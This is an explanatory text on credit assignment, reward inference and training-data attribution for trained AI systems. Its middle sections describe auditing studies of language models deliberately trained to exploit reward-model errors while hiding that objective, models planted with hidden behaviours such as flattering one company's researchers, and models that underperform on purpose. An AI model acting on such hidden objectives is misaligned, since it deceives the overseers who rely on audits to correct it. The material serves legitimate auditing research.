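| Same reward for everyone | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Difference reward | 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| COMA, if each succeeds half the time | 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½ |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

Computing exact Shapley values for n parts requires scoring all 2ⁿ combinations of them. Thirty parts have 1,073,741,824 combinations, which would take about 2,000 years to run at one minute each. For the 1,500 steps of an Agent Swarm run, the number of combinations has 452 digits. Each combination may also need several runs, because its score may vary from one run to the next.

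Sampling makes this manageable for a few dozen parts. Trying 1,000 random orders of 30 parts takes about 30,000 runs, or three weeks at one minute per run. If each part always adds either 0 or 1, the standard error of each estimate is at most 0.016.

Similar divisions take much less computation within a single network, where the experimenter can read every intermediate number. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides a change in the probability of a fixed response among the words of the prompt, using two forward passes and one backward pass. When two quantities inside the network multiply each other, the method splits their joint effect equally. For example, if one factor rises from 1 to 2 and the other from 1 to 3, the product rises by 5. The first factor alone accounts for 1, the second alone for 2, and the remaining 2 comes from both changing together, so the shares are 2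 and 3, the same as in the Shapley division. The method can't do this for a search engine or a test program outside the network.

### What each rule would teach

Suppose each check now lowers the system's score by 0.1 because of the computing time it uses. The system scores 0.8 with both checkers working and 0.9 with one. Each difference reward is −0.1, so training pushes both checkers to stop. Once one has stopped, the other's difference reward is 0.9, so it keeps checking, and the system gets its best score. If both stop in the same update, the error gets through, and training has to make them start checking again. Under the Shapley rule, a checker receives 0.4 for checking and nothing for stopping, so both continue and the system stays at 0.8.

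So the difference reward gives the better incentive here, even though the Shapley value divides credit for catching the error more sensibly. If an investigator concluded from the two zeros that neither checker mattered and removed both, the error would get through.

The quality of the incentive depends on the cases in the training set. If the set contains only easy errors that neither checker misses, difference rewards will teach the system to drop a backup it would need for harder errors.

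In the bug-fixing system, giving each agent a reward of 1 is a reasonable incentive, since any one agent's failure lowers the score by 1. But it is a mistake to read the three rewards as shares of the result. If one agent breaks, the score is 0 with or without any of the three, so every difference reward and every Shapley value is 0, and neither rule identifies the broken agent. To find it, an engineer has to replace each agent in turn with a working one, which is a different counterfactual from removing the agent.

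### What "without" means

The formula for the difference reward doesn't define "without part i". Suppose one agent writes a report, a second reviews it and a third sends it out. If an experimenter deletes the reviewer, the third agent may wait forever, and the reviewer gets credit for the entire result. If the experimenter supplies a blank review instead, the report may go out unchanged, and the reviewer's credit may be close to zero. Substituting a typical review by the same model would show only whether this review was better than usual.

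Wolpert and Tumer set the missing part's state to a fixed value, usually zero, and leave everything it did not affect as recorded. They call this operation "fictional" because the resulting history need not be one that could have happened. They consider this a strength, since nobody has to predict how the system would have developed. The method works well for designing rewards, but an investigator who wants to know what would have happened needs that prediction. Foerster and colleagues add that a suitable default action is hard to choose in many applications. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes another option, the "aristocrat utility", which compares an agent's action with its average action.

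The other parts may also adapt when one is removed. For example, a writer who knows that nobody will review the report may take more care over it. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) reports that on a hard task that involved rebuilding a database tool, the model GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests alone and 77% when it could hand work to subagents, which are helper agents under its direction. By that comparison, the subagents are worth 30 points. But with simpler help, such as self-checking or a fresh context, the lone agent reached 75%, only 2 points less than with subagents. Subagents also added only 2 points to a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which passed 88% of the tests alone.

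These figures are all correct, but each compares the subagents with a different alternative, so anyone stating what the subagents contributed has to name the alternative. When an agent directs others, even listing the alternatives is difficult, because someone has to work out what would have happened if it had created a different set of subagents. *Orchestration Traces* gives this as a reason why assigning credit to such an agent is harder than assigning it to the subagents.

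### Replaying an attempt with the same luck

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, July 2026) applies Shapley values to a single agent's steps. The method replays an attempt with some of its actions replaced, keeps the original chance events wherever the replay matches the original, and compares the results.

One of their examples shows why keeping the chance events helps. A coin toss adds 100 or 0 to the reward, and the right action adds 1. If the two runs are independent, the coin gives the difference in reward a standard deviation of about 71, so the average difference would reach three times its standard error only after roughly 45,000 pairs of runs. If the replay keeps the same coin toss, a single pair gives the exact answer, 1.

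Each replay replaces a random group of actions, and the result updates the estimates for every step at once. The method therefore does not need all 2ⁿ combinations. In one test, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, which also carried noise with a standard deviation of 10. The new method learned the right action in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% of runs for REINFORCE, an older training method, and about 5% for PPO, a widely used one. The replays doubled the number of steps per episode, but the method needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO.

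Another test used a chain of up to 25 steps, in which every action had to be right and each step offered a smaller immediate reward. All the methods started with a record of one perfect attempt. The older methods were failing by 15 steps. The new method could handle longer chains but did worse on the longest ones, because replacing actions at random almost always broke the chain and most replays earned nothing. With 16 replays per attempt, it needed fewer episodes than the older methods but no less simulation overall.

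The choice of replacement matters too. In a small maze, an agent takes 13 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach the goal. When Li and colleagues drew the replacement actions at random, the steps shared the credit almost evenly. When they used a navigator that heads for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, since the navigator would have taken them anyway.

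For training, they draw replacements from the agent's own current policy and prove that the best policy stays the same. This would also correct the excess credit that the Shapley rule gives the two checkers. If each checks half the time, a check raises the system's reward by 0.5 on average, because the other checker has skipped half the time. Shapley values give checking 0.75 more credit than skipping if they treat a replaced checker as absent, but exactly 0.5 more if they redraw its action from its own policy.

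All these experiments used tiny simulated worlds. The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and it assumes chance events at different steps are independent.

### Predicting the consequences

*TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) studies a real data-analysis agent at a large e-commerce company. The agent answers business questions by calling tools, and the tools' outputs pile up in its context. A small policy decides how much of each output to keep. If it discards something the agent needs later, the agent has to call the tool again. At the end, the session gets one reward for all these decisions, based on whether the answer was right and how much text the agent processed. Repeated calls also bring penalties during the session.

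To divide the credit, Lin and colleagues trained an outcome model that predicts repeated calls, total text and the chance of success. For each tool output, they compared the model's prediction for the agent's actual decision with its prediction for keeping that output in full. They used 120 questions from the company's logs, 80 for training and 40 for testing. The finished policy reduced the amount of text by 29% to 46% compared with keeping every output in full, depending on how the system shortened the outputs. Its success rate was 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points higher than when credit was spread evenly over the tools.

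They also checked the predictions directly by running the agent forward from saved session snapshots, once with the original decisions and once with one output kept in full. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.66, and the predicted direction was right in 84% of cases. That is good enough to improve training, but about one credit in six would have pushed training in the wrong direction.

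Because the comparison changes one output at a time, it has the same weakness as the difference reward. Suppose two outputs contain the same sales figure, and the policy discards both. Keeping either would have saved the session, so the comparison blames each decision for the full loss, and the total blame is twice the loss.

TRACER needed a human-verified answer and five reference runs for every question, with nothing discarded. The direct check also needed snapshots from which the agent could continue. An agent that has sent an email or placed an order can't go back to an earlier snapshot, and for much of its work nobody has a verified answer. Lin and colleagues do not claim the outcome model's credits are guaranteed to be causal.

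### When the log leaves out the state

Zhang proves that a log of text, actions and rewards may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or harmed. For example, suppose a server is busy on half of all days and quiet on the rest, and the log doesn't record which. The agent uses tool A on busy days and tool B on quiet days, and it always succeeds. Two different situations would produce this same log, however long it is. If A works every day and B works only on quiet days, choosing A over B raises the success rate from 50% to 100%. If B works every day and A works only on busy days, choosing A over B lowers it from 100% to 50%.

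An experimenter could measure the effect of the tool choice by restoring the server's state and trying the other tool. Zhang shows that such comparisons give an unbiased estimate of the average effect if both branches continue under the same policy and grader. Feeding the old text back into the model is not equivalent, because it restores neither the server's state nor the model's exact internal state. The estimate also applies only to the alternative action the experimenter chose.

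### Why equal credit often works

Training often succeeds without dividing credit precisely among steps. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO, which rewarded correct answers and gave every token in an attempt the same credit. The model writes about 23,000 tokens per problem on a hard mathematics competition. In the TRACER experiments, equal credit alone gave success rates of 71% to 76%. When Li and colleagues removed the noise from one of their tests, several older methods matched or outperformed theirs.

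Equal credit works because small, consistent effects outweigh noise over many attempts, as in the earlier example of a 0.02 deduction. A helpful step appears more often in good attempts than in bad ones, so training gradually makes it more likely. This takes longer when attempts are long and noisy, because the few steps that matter are harder to distinguish from the thousands that don't. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter attempts.

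Giving every step in an attempt equal credit may be enough for a trainer who only wants a better model, but it doesn't show someone investigating a habit which steps affected the reward. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) notes that group statistics summarise whole attempts without identifying the step that changed the outcome. If a model tends to apologise in the same attempts where it tests its code, the reward for working code also reinforces the apologies, even if no grader favours them. Comparing attempts that contain only one of these habits could separate their effects, but the log has no such attempts if the habits always occur together.

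Equal credit is still easier to reconstruct, because anyone with the scores and the training settings can work out which advantage each token received, whether or not it reflects the token's contribution. Finer credit requires better records. For example, TRACER refits its outcome model every five episodes after an initial period, so recomputing its credits would require every version of that model. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main agent together with its subagents and has a judge assess each subagent's report, with +1 for a helpful contribution and 0 for an inconclusive one. Reconstructing that credit means finding out what the judge tends to rate as helpful.

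## Inferring the reward from the trained system alone

Someone outside the company that trained a model usually has no reward log. A regulator or a customer can watch what the model does, perhaps try it on new inputs, and work backwards to a reward that would explain its behaviour. Computer scientists call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave methods for doing it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and they identified the main difficulty, which is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well.

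### Different rewards, same behaviour

The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything. *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) points out that every policy is optimal under that reward, so it fits any behavior the observer has seen. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards that are zero in most situations and leave a large gap between the best action and the next best. This produces a usable answer, but the trainer's actual reward need not have had either property.

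The best behaviour also stays the same if the designer doubles every reward or applies the reward shaping described earlier, R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with any score Φ. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also proved that any other kind of change could alter which behaviour is best, unless we know more about the environment.

Shaping can make a reward look very different. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 10 for reaching the exit and zero for everything else, and γ is 0.9. The value of the best route is 10 from one step away, 9 from two steps away and 8.1 from three. If those values are used as Φ, with Φ set to zero at the exit, every step along the best route has a shaped reward of zero, including the last one, where it is 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10. Stepping back from two squares away to three gives 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. The shaped reward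 penalizes mistakes and never rewards success, but the same route is best under both rewards. An observer who sees an agent walk straight to the exit can't tell which reward it was trained on.

### What different observations can settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of a reward various kinds of data can reveal. The selected results below assume unlimited data and a fixed environment.

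| What the observer sees | What stays unknown |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions best |
| How often the agent takes each action, if it favours better actions by a known formula | Shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| The exact total reward of every complete episode | Shaping that leaves the totals unchanged, and the reward for steps nobody can reach |
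| How often a fallible judge prefers one complete episode to another | Shaping that adds the same amount to every total, and the reward for steps nobody can reach |
| How often a fallible judge prefers one fragment of an episode to another | Only the reward for impossible steps |

A judge's mistakes help an observer infer the size of reward differences. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B in 73% of comparisons, and A to C in 95%. On the usual model of human error, the odds of a preference grow exponentially with the difference in reward, so the gap between A and C is about three times the gap between A and B. A judge who never made mistakes would choose A every time in both cases, so the observer would learn only that A has a higher reward than B and C.

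This works only if the judge's mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people's behaviour rarely fits such formulas perfectly. If a judge is careless 5% of the time, the 95% doesn't measure how much better A is than C.

### The reward implied by a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so an investigator who can read those probabilities has much more to go on than one who sees only the model's favourite answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the training objective described earlier, reward minus a penalty for straying from the reference model. They rearrange the formula for the best policy to give the reward:

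r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + c(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π and π_ref are the answer's probabilities under the trained and reference models, and β is the strength of the penalty. If training made one answer more likely relative to another answer to the same prompt, the formula gives it a higher reward. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to train models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. An investigator can also use it to estimate the reward a finished model was trained on.

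The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to one prompt, but not when we compare answers to different prompts. If a grader had given 100 extra points to every answer to one prompt, the best policy would be the same. We therefore can't tell from the model's probabilities whether a good poem earned more reward than a good proof. This would matter to anyone who used the reconstructed reward to train an agent that chooses its own tasks.

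The formula is exact only if training used this penalty and reached the best possible policy, and the investigator needs to know β and the reference model to apply it. Real training stops before reaching the best policy. Without any penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer, so if a model gave another answer 20% of the time, that 20% would depend more on when training stopped than on how much the scores differed.

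### When the starting model is unknown

Suppose a model now chooses answer 1 with probability 0.8 and answer 2 with probability 0.2. The implied difference in reward is β·[log(0.8/p) − log(0.2/(1 − p))], where p is the probability the reference model gave to answer 1.

| Reference model's probabilities | Implied reward for answer 1 minus answer 2 |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | +1.39β |
| 80% and 20% | 0 |
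| 90% and 10% | −0.81β |

If the reference model was evenly split between the two answers, training favoured answer 1. If it already chose answer 1 nine times out of ten, training favoured answer 2, even though the finished model still prefers answer 1. A wrong guess about the reference model can therefore reverse the inferred difference in reward, while a wrong guess about β changes only its size.

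Each stage of training adds another possible reference model. Suppose the pretrained model was split 50/50 between two answers, supervised fine-tuning moved it to 90/10, and reward training brought it back to 80/20. Using the pretrained model as the reference gives a reward difference of +1.39β, whose sign matches the direction of training as a whole but is the opposite of what the graders rewarded. The log odds changed by +2.20 during fine-tuning and −0.81 during reward training, but comparing the pretrained and final models gives only the sum. A second round of reward training, with different graders and a different β, would add a third term to that sum.

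To separate the training stages, an outsider would need a copy of the model saved between them, and even a company that publishes its models may release only the first and the last. Trainers can have this problem too. When Rafailov and colleagues had preference data but not the model that wrote the answers, they trained a substitute to imitate the preferred answers, which an outsider without the preference data can't do.

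### Reconstruction from samples before and after training

Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested reconstruction on models whose reward they knew. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to write less toxic text, using rewards from a grader network that classifies comments as toxic or not. They then generated text from each model before and after this training, and trained a new network to score the "after" text higher. If the new network had learned the grader's standard, it should also be able to classify toxic comments.

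In the first version of the paper, the best reconstructed rewards classified 80.4% of the text correctly for the smaller model and 78.2% for the larger one. The latest version reports up to 85%. But the correlation between reconstructed and true scores was low and unstable, so a network could classify most of the text correctly without reproducing the true scores.

Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the original models with the reconstructed rewards. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's probability of producing toxic text was 12.4% before reward training, 4.1% after training with the true grader and 3.5% after training with the reconstructed reward. The larger model went from 23.7% to 23.5% with the true grader and to 24.7% with the reconstructed reward. Training with the true grader barely changed the larger model on this measure, which may have left little evidence for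 inferring the reward.

When the researchers repeated the reconstruction with identical settings, accuracy for the smaller model ranged from below 30% to above 80%. They attribute this spread to the many rewards that fit the same behaviour, although unstable training could explain part of it. Chance accuracy is 50%, so some reconstructions had the standard more or less backwards. The researchers found their best networks only after many attempts, and could recognise them because the right answers were available for comparison. An outsider with ten reconstructions and no true grader wouldn't know which one to trust.

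In *IR^3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) got steadier results with a 7-billion-parameter model. They showed a network five answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the starting model, and trained it to pick out the trained model's answer. The best score for this task is the logarithm in the implied-reward formula plus a constant for each prompt, so the method estimates the implied reward from samples alone. They tested it on models trained with five known reward models, and the rank correlation between reconstructed and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89.

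They then trained the starting model again with each reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original trained model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 objectives, had the worst result on both measures. This is only one case, but we would expect it if complicated graders are harder to reconstruct.

Both teams knew the true starting model, and a single stage of reward training separated it from the finished model. The example of the 80/20 model shows how much less they could have inferred about the reward without that knowledge.

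Beigi and colleagues also split the reconstructed reward into features to find the ones that had encouraged bad habits. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, they found 22 features, including restating a point and adding unnecessary caveats. The method needed roughly 100 to 500 examples of the habit, so it is less useful for finding a habit nobody has thought of.

### Whether an approximate reward is enough

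Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards can produce the same policy, but argue that they only need one that explains how training changed the model's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues argue more generally that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. For example, someone who only wants another agent to walk to the exit of the same maze can use either the reward that gives points for success or the one that deducts points for mistakes.

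But people often want to know a reward so that they can predict behaviour in new circumstances, and Skalse and colleagues prove that the ambiguity can then be very harmful. Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road, which earns 0, or a shortcut, which ends in a dry street half the time and a flooded one otherwise. One possible reward is 1 for either street. Another is 100 for the dry street and −98 for the flooded one. The shortcut earns 1 on average under both, so watching the trained robot wouldn't reveal which reward it was trained on. If the weather changes and the shortcut always floods, the shortcut is still the better route under the first reward, but under the second it earns 98 less than the main road.

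This result applies to rewards that depend on how an action turns out. If the reward depended only on the situation and the action, this particular ambiguity would disappear. Watching the robot in several climates would also help, which is why Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments.

Tests on language models have found smaller losses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares an ordinary reward model with the reward implied by a model trained using Rafailov and colleagues' method. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but on five datasets unlike it, the implied reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines why the two kinds of reward model generalise differently.

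A loss of 3% may be acceptable to someone training another chatbot. It is less reassuring to an auditor looking for rare, harmful behaviour, because two explanations can agree on nearly every ordinary prompt but disagree on the few that would reveal that behaviour.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built a model with this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They listed 52 fictional reward-model errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that described all 52. Then they used supervised fine-tuning and reward training to teach it to exploit 47 of the errors, and left the other five out of this training. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

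We could say that this model learned 47 habits, or that it learned to do whatever it expects a reward model to like. Either description fits the behaviour that the training reinforced. To find out which was right, Marks and colleagues needed inputs outside that training. The model also exploited the five errors they had held back. When they gave it a news article about a new error, a supposed preference for blocks of code, it sometimes added needless code blocks to its answer to an unrelated question. A list of 47 habits would not have predicted either result. (A later section discusses whether ordinary reward training produces the same disposition.)

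Four teams who knew nothing about the training then audited the model. Three had its weights (the numbers that make up the network) and samples of its training data. The fourth could only send it prompts and read the answers.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
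| 4 | Prompts and answers only | No | More than 70 |

A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. On Team 1, one researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of those features led the team to the invented documents. Team 2 first listed the model's odd habits, such as ending an answer with an irrelevant film recommendation, and eventually found the documents through a similar feature.

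Team 3 had the weights but only sent the model prompts. It wrote the beginning of the model's answer as private notes about what not to mention, then let the model continue. Across hundreds of these continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study, which would have been enough to find the documents by keyword. By then the team was also searching for a fictional name that appeared in both the reward-training data and one of the invented documents, and that search found the documents slightly sooner.

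All three successful teams therefore found the answer in the training data. Only about one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents they received was relevant, but those described the errors explicitly. Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours. It couldn't rule out that the developers had trained each odd habit directly, whereas the other teams could see from the data that some habits never appeared in the fine-tuning or reward-training examples.

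Marks and colleagues think Team 4 could have succeeded in principle, because the model describes all the errors when asked about the Oxford study by name. The teams also differed in size and experience, so their four results don't establish exactly how much access to the training data helped. The model had learned to hide its objective, which made the task unusually hard. However, the training data included a plain explanation of the behaviour's cause, which made the task unusually easy for anyone with access to it, and real training data may never include such a plain explanation.

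### Audits with planted behaviours in 2026

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of audit on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many passages of plain text, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format.

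These results are better than Team 4's, but the task was easier because the agent had to name one behaviour, while Team 4 had to find the common cause of dozens. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, in which prompts and answers alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and then had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It was 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger kind. An auditor who finds nothing therefore can't judge how reassuring that is without knowing how the developer trained the model, and an outsider usually doesn't know.

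A model's outputs sometimes reveal part of its training data. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through conversation. When a tool made the model write the user's messages instead of its own, the model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained less strongly against confessing.

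Another tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced success to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, so the agent pursued false leads. So even a frank answer about what a model's training rewarded is weak evidence unless there is something to check it against.

An auditor who lacks the model's own starting point might compare the model with others instead. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) does this by removing the internal activity that a panel of reference models can account for and examining what is left. The test models had planted objectives, which included promoting a fictional dessert and defending Ptolemy's astronomy. In all six paired runs, across two families of models, the feature for the planted objective ranked first. But the experimenters ranked the features by comparing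 text that showed the objective with text that didn't, which required knowing the objective in advance. An auditor without that knowledge would first have to find a prompt that brings the objective out.

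## Tracing a behaviour to the rewards that caused it

A developer usually has the training log that outside auditors lack, and can look up every reward a model received. But if the finished model has an odd habit, the log doesn't show which rewards caused it. To find out, the developer would need to know how often the model would show the habit if a particular reward or rollout had been left out of training, and that training run never took place. Researchers call the attempt to work this out *training-data attribution*.

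### Training again without the suspects

The direct method is *leave-out retraining*. The developer removes the suspected rollouts, trains again from the same starting model and measures how much less often the habit appears. Training involves random choices, so two runs with identical settings can produce noticeably different models. The developer has to repeat the comparison with several random seeds, the numbers that fix those choices. Another run should leave out the same number of randomly chosen rollouts, to check whether removing any data would have weakened the habit.

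This gives the most trustworthy answer, but it takes a lot of compute. Testing each rollout separately in a run with 16,000 rollouts would take 16,000 more runs, or almost two years at an hour each.

Removing rollouts one at a time may also show no effect for any of them. In the mailbox example, deleting any one of the 25 "urgent" labels changed nothing. Garima, Liu and colleagues raise the same problem in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). If a dataset contains near copies of an example, deleting one copy will probably have no effect, even if the copies matter together. Testing every pair of rollouts instead would take 128 million runs, so the developer needs to suspect particular rollouts before starting.

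### Estimating the effect without retraining

The methods that need less computation use *gradients*. A gradient is a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the model's error on an example (its *loss*) would rise if that parameter increased. Training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to estimate what would happen without one training example. The change in the loss on a test example is approximately

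(1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z),

where z is the removed example, n is the number of training examples and ∇L is a gradient. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move. Its inverse accounts for how firmly the other examples hold the parameters in place.

For example, a program might have a single parameter, the delivery time it predicts for every parcel. It was trained on 100 deliveries that took 30 minutes on average, including one that took 130. If the loss is half the squared error, that delivery's gradient is 30 − 130 = −100 and the Hessian H is 1. The estimated change in the parameter from removing that delivery is (1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z), or −1 minute. The exact change is −1.01 minutes.

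The formula assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and that training reached the bottom of the bowl. Large neural networks don't meet these assumptions. A network with a billion parameters would also have a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so Koh and Liang approximate the product without writing the matrix out. On a network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging, their estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of actual retraining.

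Koh and Liang also used the method on a fault with a known cause. From the records of 20,000 hospital patients, they removed 20 of the 24 children, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. A model trained on these records made many mistakes about other children. When they traced one of the mistakes, the four remaining children each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

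Garima and colleagues' method, TracIn, follows the training run step by step. It adds up

η · ∇L(test) · ∇L(z)

over every step that used the example z, where η is the size of the step. Suppose a model has two parameters and η is 0.01. If the training example's gradient is (2, 1) and the test example's is (1, 1), their product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so the step lowered the test loss by about 0.03. If the test example's gradient were (−1, 1), the product would be −1 and the step would have raised the loss by about 0.01.

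TracIn doesn't need a Hessian, but it assumes small steps and a simple form of gradient descent. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the ideal version also assumes training on one example at a time, which would be far too slow in practice. The usual version computes gradients only at a few saved copies of the model (checkpoints), and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may make the estimates less accurate.

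TracIn divides the improvement made during training among the training examples, rather than measuring the effect of removing each one. Ten copies of a useful example therefore each get a share of the credit. This helps the developer find the copies, but it doesn't show what would happen without one of them.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the trained network with a much simpler model that behaves similarly for small changes in the parameters. It shrinks the gradients by random projection, applies a known formula for how removing a training example affects the simpler model, and averages the results over a handful of trained networks. On two standard tasks, it was about as accurate as a method that trains thousands of models, and 100 to 1,000 times faster. TRAK assumes that the simpler model is a good substitute, that training minimised the loss on a fixed dataset,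 and that the effects of separate examples add up.

Park and colleagues also proposed a test for any such method, the linear datamodeling score. The experimenter trains models on many random subsets of the data, predicts each model's output by adding the scores of the examples in its subset, and computes the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A perfect method would score 1 and a useless one about 0. The test requires 100 to 500 training runs, which is too much computation for a very large model.

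### Removing a rollout changes the rollouts after it

All three estimates assume that the rest of the data would have stayed the same, which is false when the model produces its own rollouts. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, and training compares four answers at a time. About 3.9% of the groups contain a goblin answer, and a grader can favour goblin answers only in those groups. If an early reward raises the rate to 2%, the share of groups with a goblin answer rises to 7.8%, so later training has about twice as many opportunities to strengthen the habit. Removing the early rollout from the log does not remove the extra goblin mentions that its reward caused in later rollouts.

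Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, describe this as a circular dependency between the data and the model, and warn that ignoring it may cause errors that grow exponentially over successive rounds of training. They avoid the problem by applying TracIn to one round at a time. In each round, the current policy produces a batch of rollouts and is then trained on them, so the data stay fixed until the next round. They acknowledge that the resulting scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation.

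*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the estimate over several rounds. It defines a rollout step's influence as how much the final result would have changed if training had left the step out and later rollouts had changed accordingly. It splits this influence into an optimisation effect, which comes from later updates starting at different parameters, and a sampling effect, which comes from the altered policy producing different data.

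To check the estimates, Liu and colleagues retrained two simulated walking robots on subsets of the data, with fresh rollouts in the later round. TracIn had linear datamodeling scores of 0.06 and 0.14, compared with 0.19 and 0.22 for their own method. Leaving out the sampling effect made almost no difference.

That is encouraging, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds, and a habit may take hundreds of rounds to develop. Liu and colleagues prove that the sampling effect grows slowly if the training steps shrink in a particular way, but say it might still be large in other settings. A score of 0.22 is also weak evidence against any particular rollout.

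Judging from one round of training can even be wrong about whether an example helps or harms. In a simulated moon landing, Liu and colleagues found examples that seemed harmful in the short term but improved the final policy, including one that helped to steady the lander.

### Deleting an update, changing a reward and rerunning training

"Without this reward" can mean deleting the update that a rollout caused, keeping the update but changing the reward, or rerunning training with fresh rollouts after making either change.

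Deleting an attempt's update can have a different effect from changing its reward, even within one group of attempts. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives the successful one an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the developer deletes only the successful attempt's update, training still makes the three failures less likely. If the developer changes its reward to 0 instead, all four scores are equal, so none of the attempts has any effect.

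Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, compared deleting updates with changing rewards in a system small enough to give exact answers. Their agent drives a simulated car and keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for each action in each situation. After each action it updates the table by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α is the step size and γ discounts later rewards. With the starting table and the log of updates, Irfan and colleagues could replay training and get exactly the same final table.

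They then replayed it with changes to the "bad experiences", which were steps where the car hit something, left the road or made a smaller mistake such as touching the edge of its lane. One replay deleted the updates from these steps, and another kept the updates but removed the penalties. The agent from each replay then drove from 40 new starting positions.

| Training stage | Goals reached with the full log | With bad experiences deleted | With only their penalties removed |
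|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the other three stages, the changes shifted the result by at most two goals. On the loop and with the pedestrian, removing only the penalties did more damage than deleting the whole experience. A dangerous action still earned a reward for moving the car forward, so without the penalty its value could rise until the agent preferred it.

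The replays can also trace a single decision. At one junction the agent braked and steered left, which it valued above accelerating straight ahead by a margin of 6.14. In training episode 435, going straight from the same situation had taken the car off the road. Deleting that one experience changed the margin to −1.49, so the agent went straight. Removing only the experience's penalty left a margin of 0.48, so the agent still turned. The penalty therefore accounted for 5.66 of the 7.63 change in the margin, and the rest of the experience for 1.97.

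These results are exact for the log, but an agent trained without the penalties would have driven differently and produced a different log. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once. They also had no control that deleted an equal number of ordinary updates. The bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in the full task, so some of the damage may come from losing that much data.

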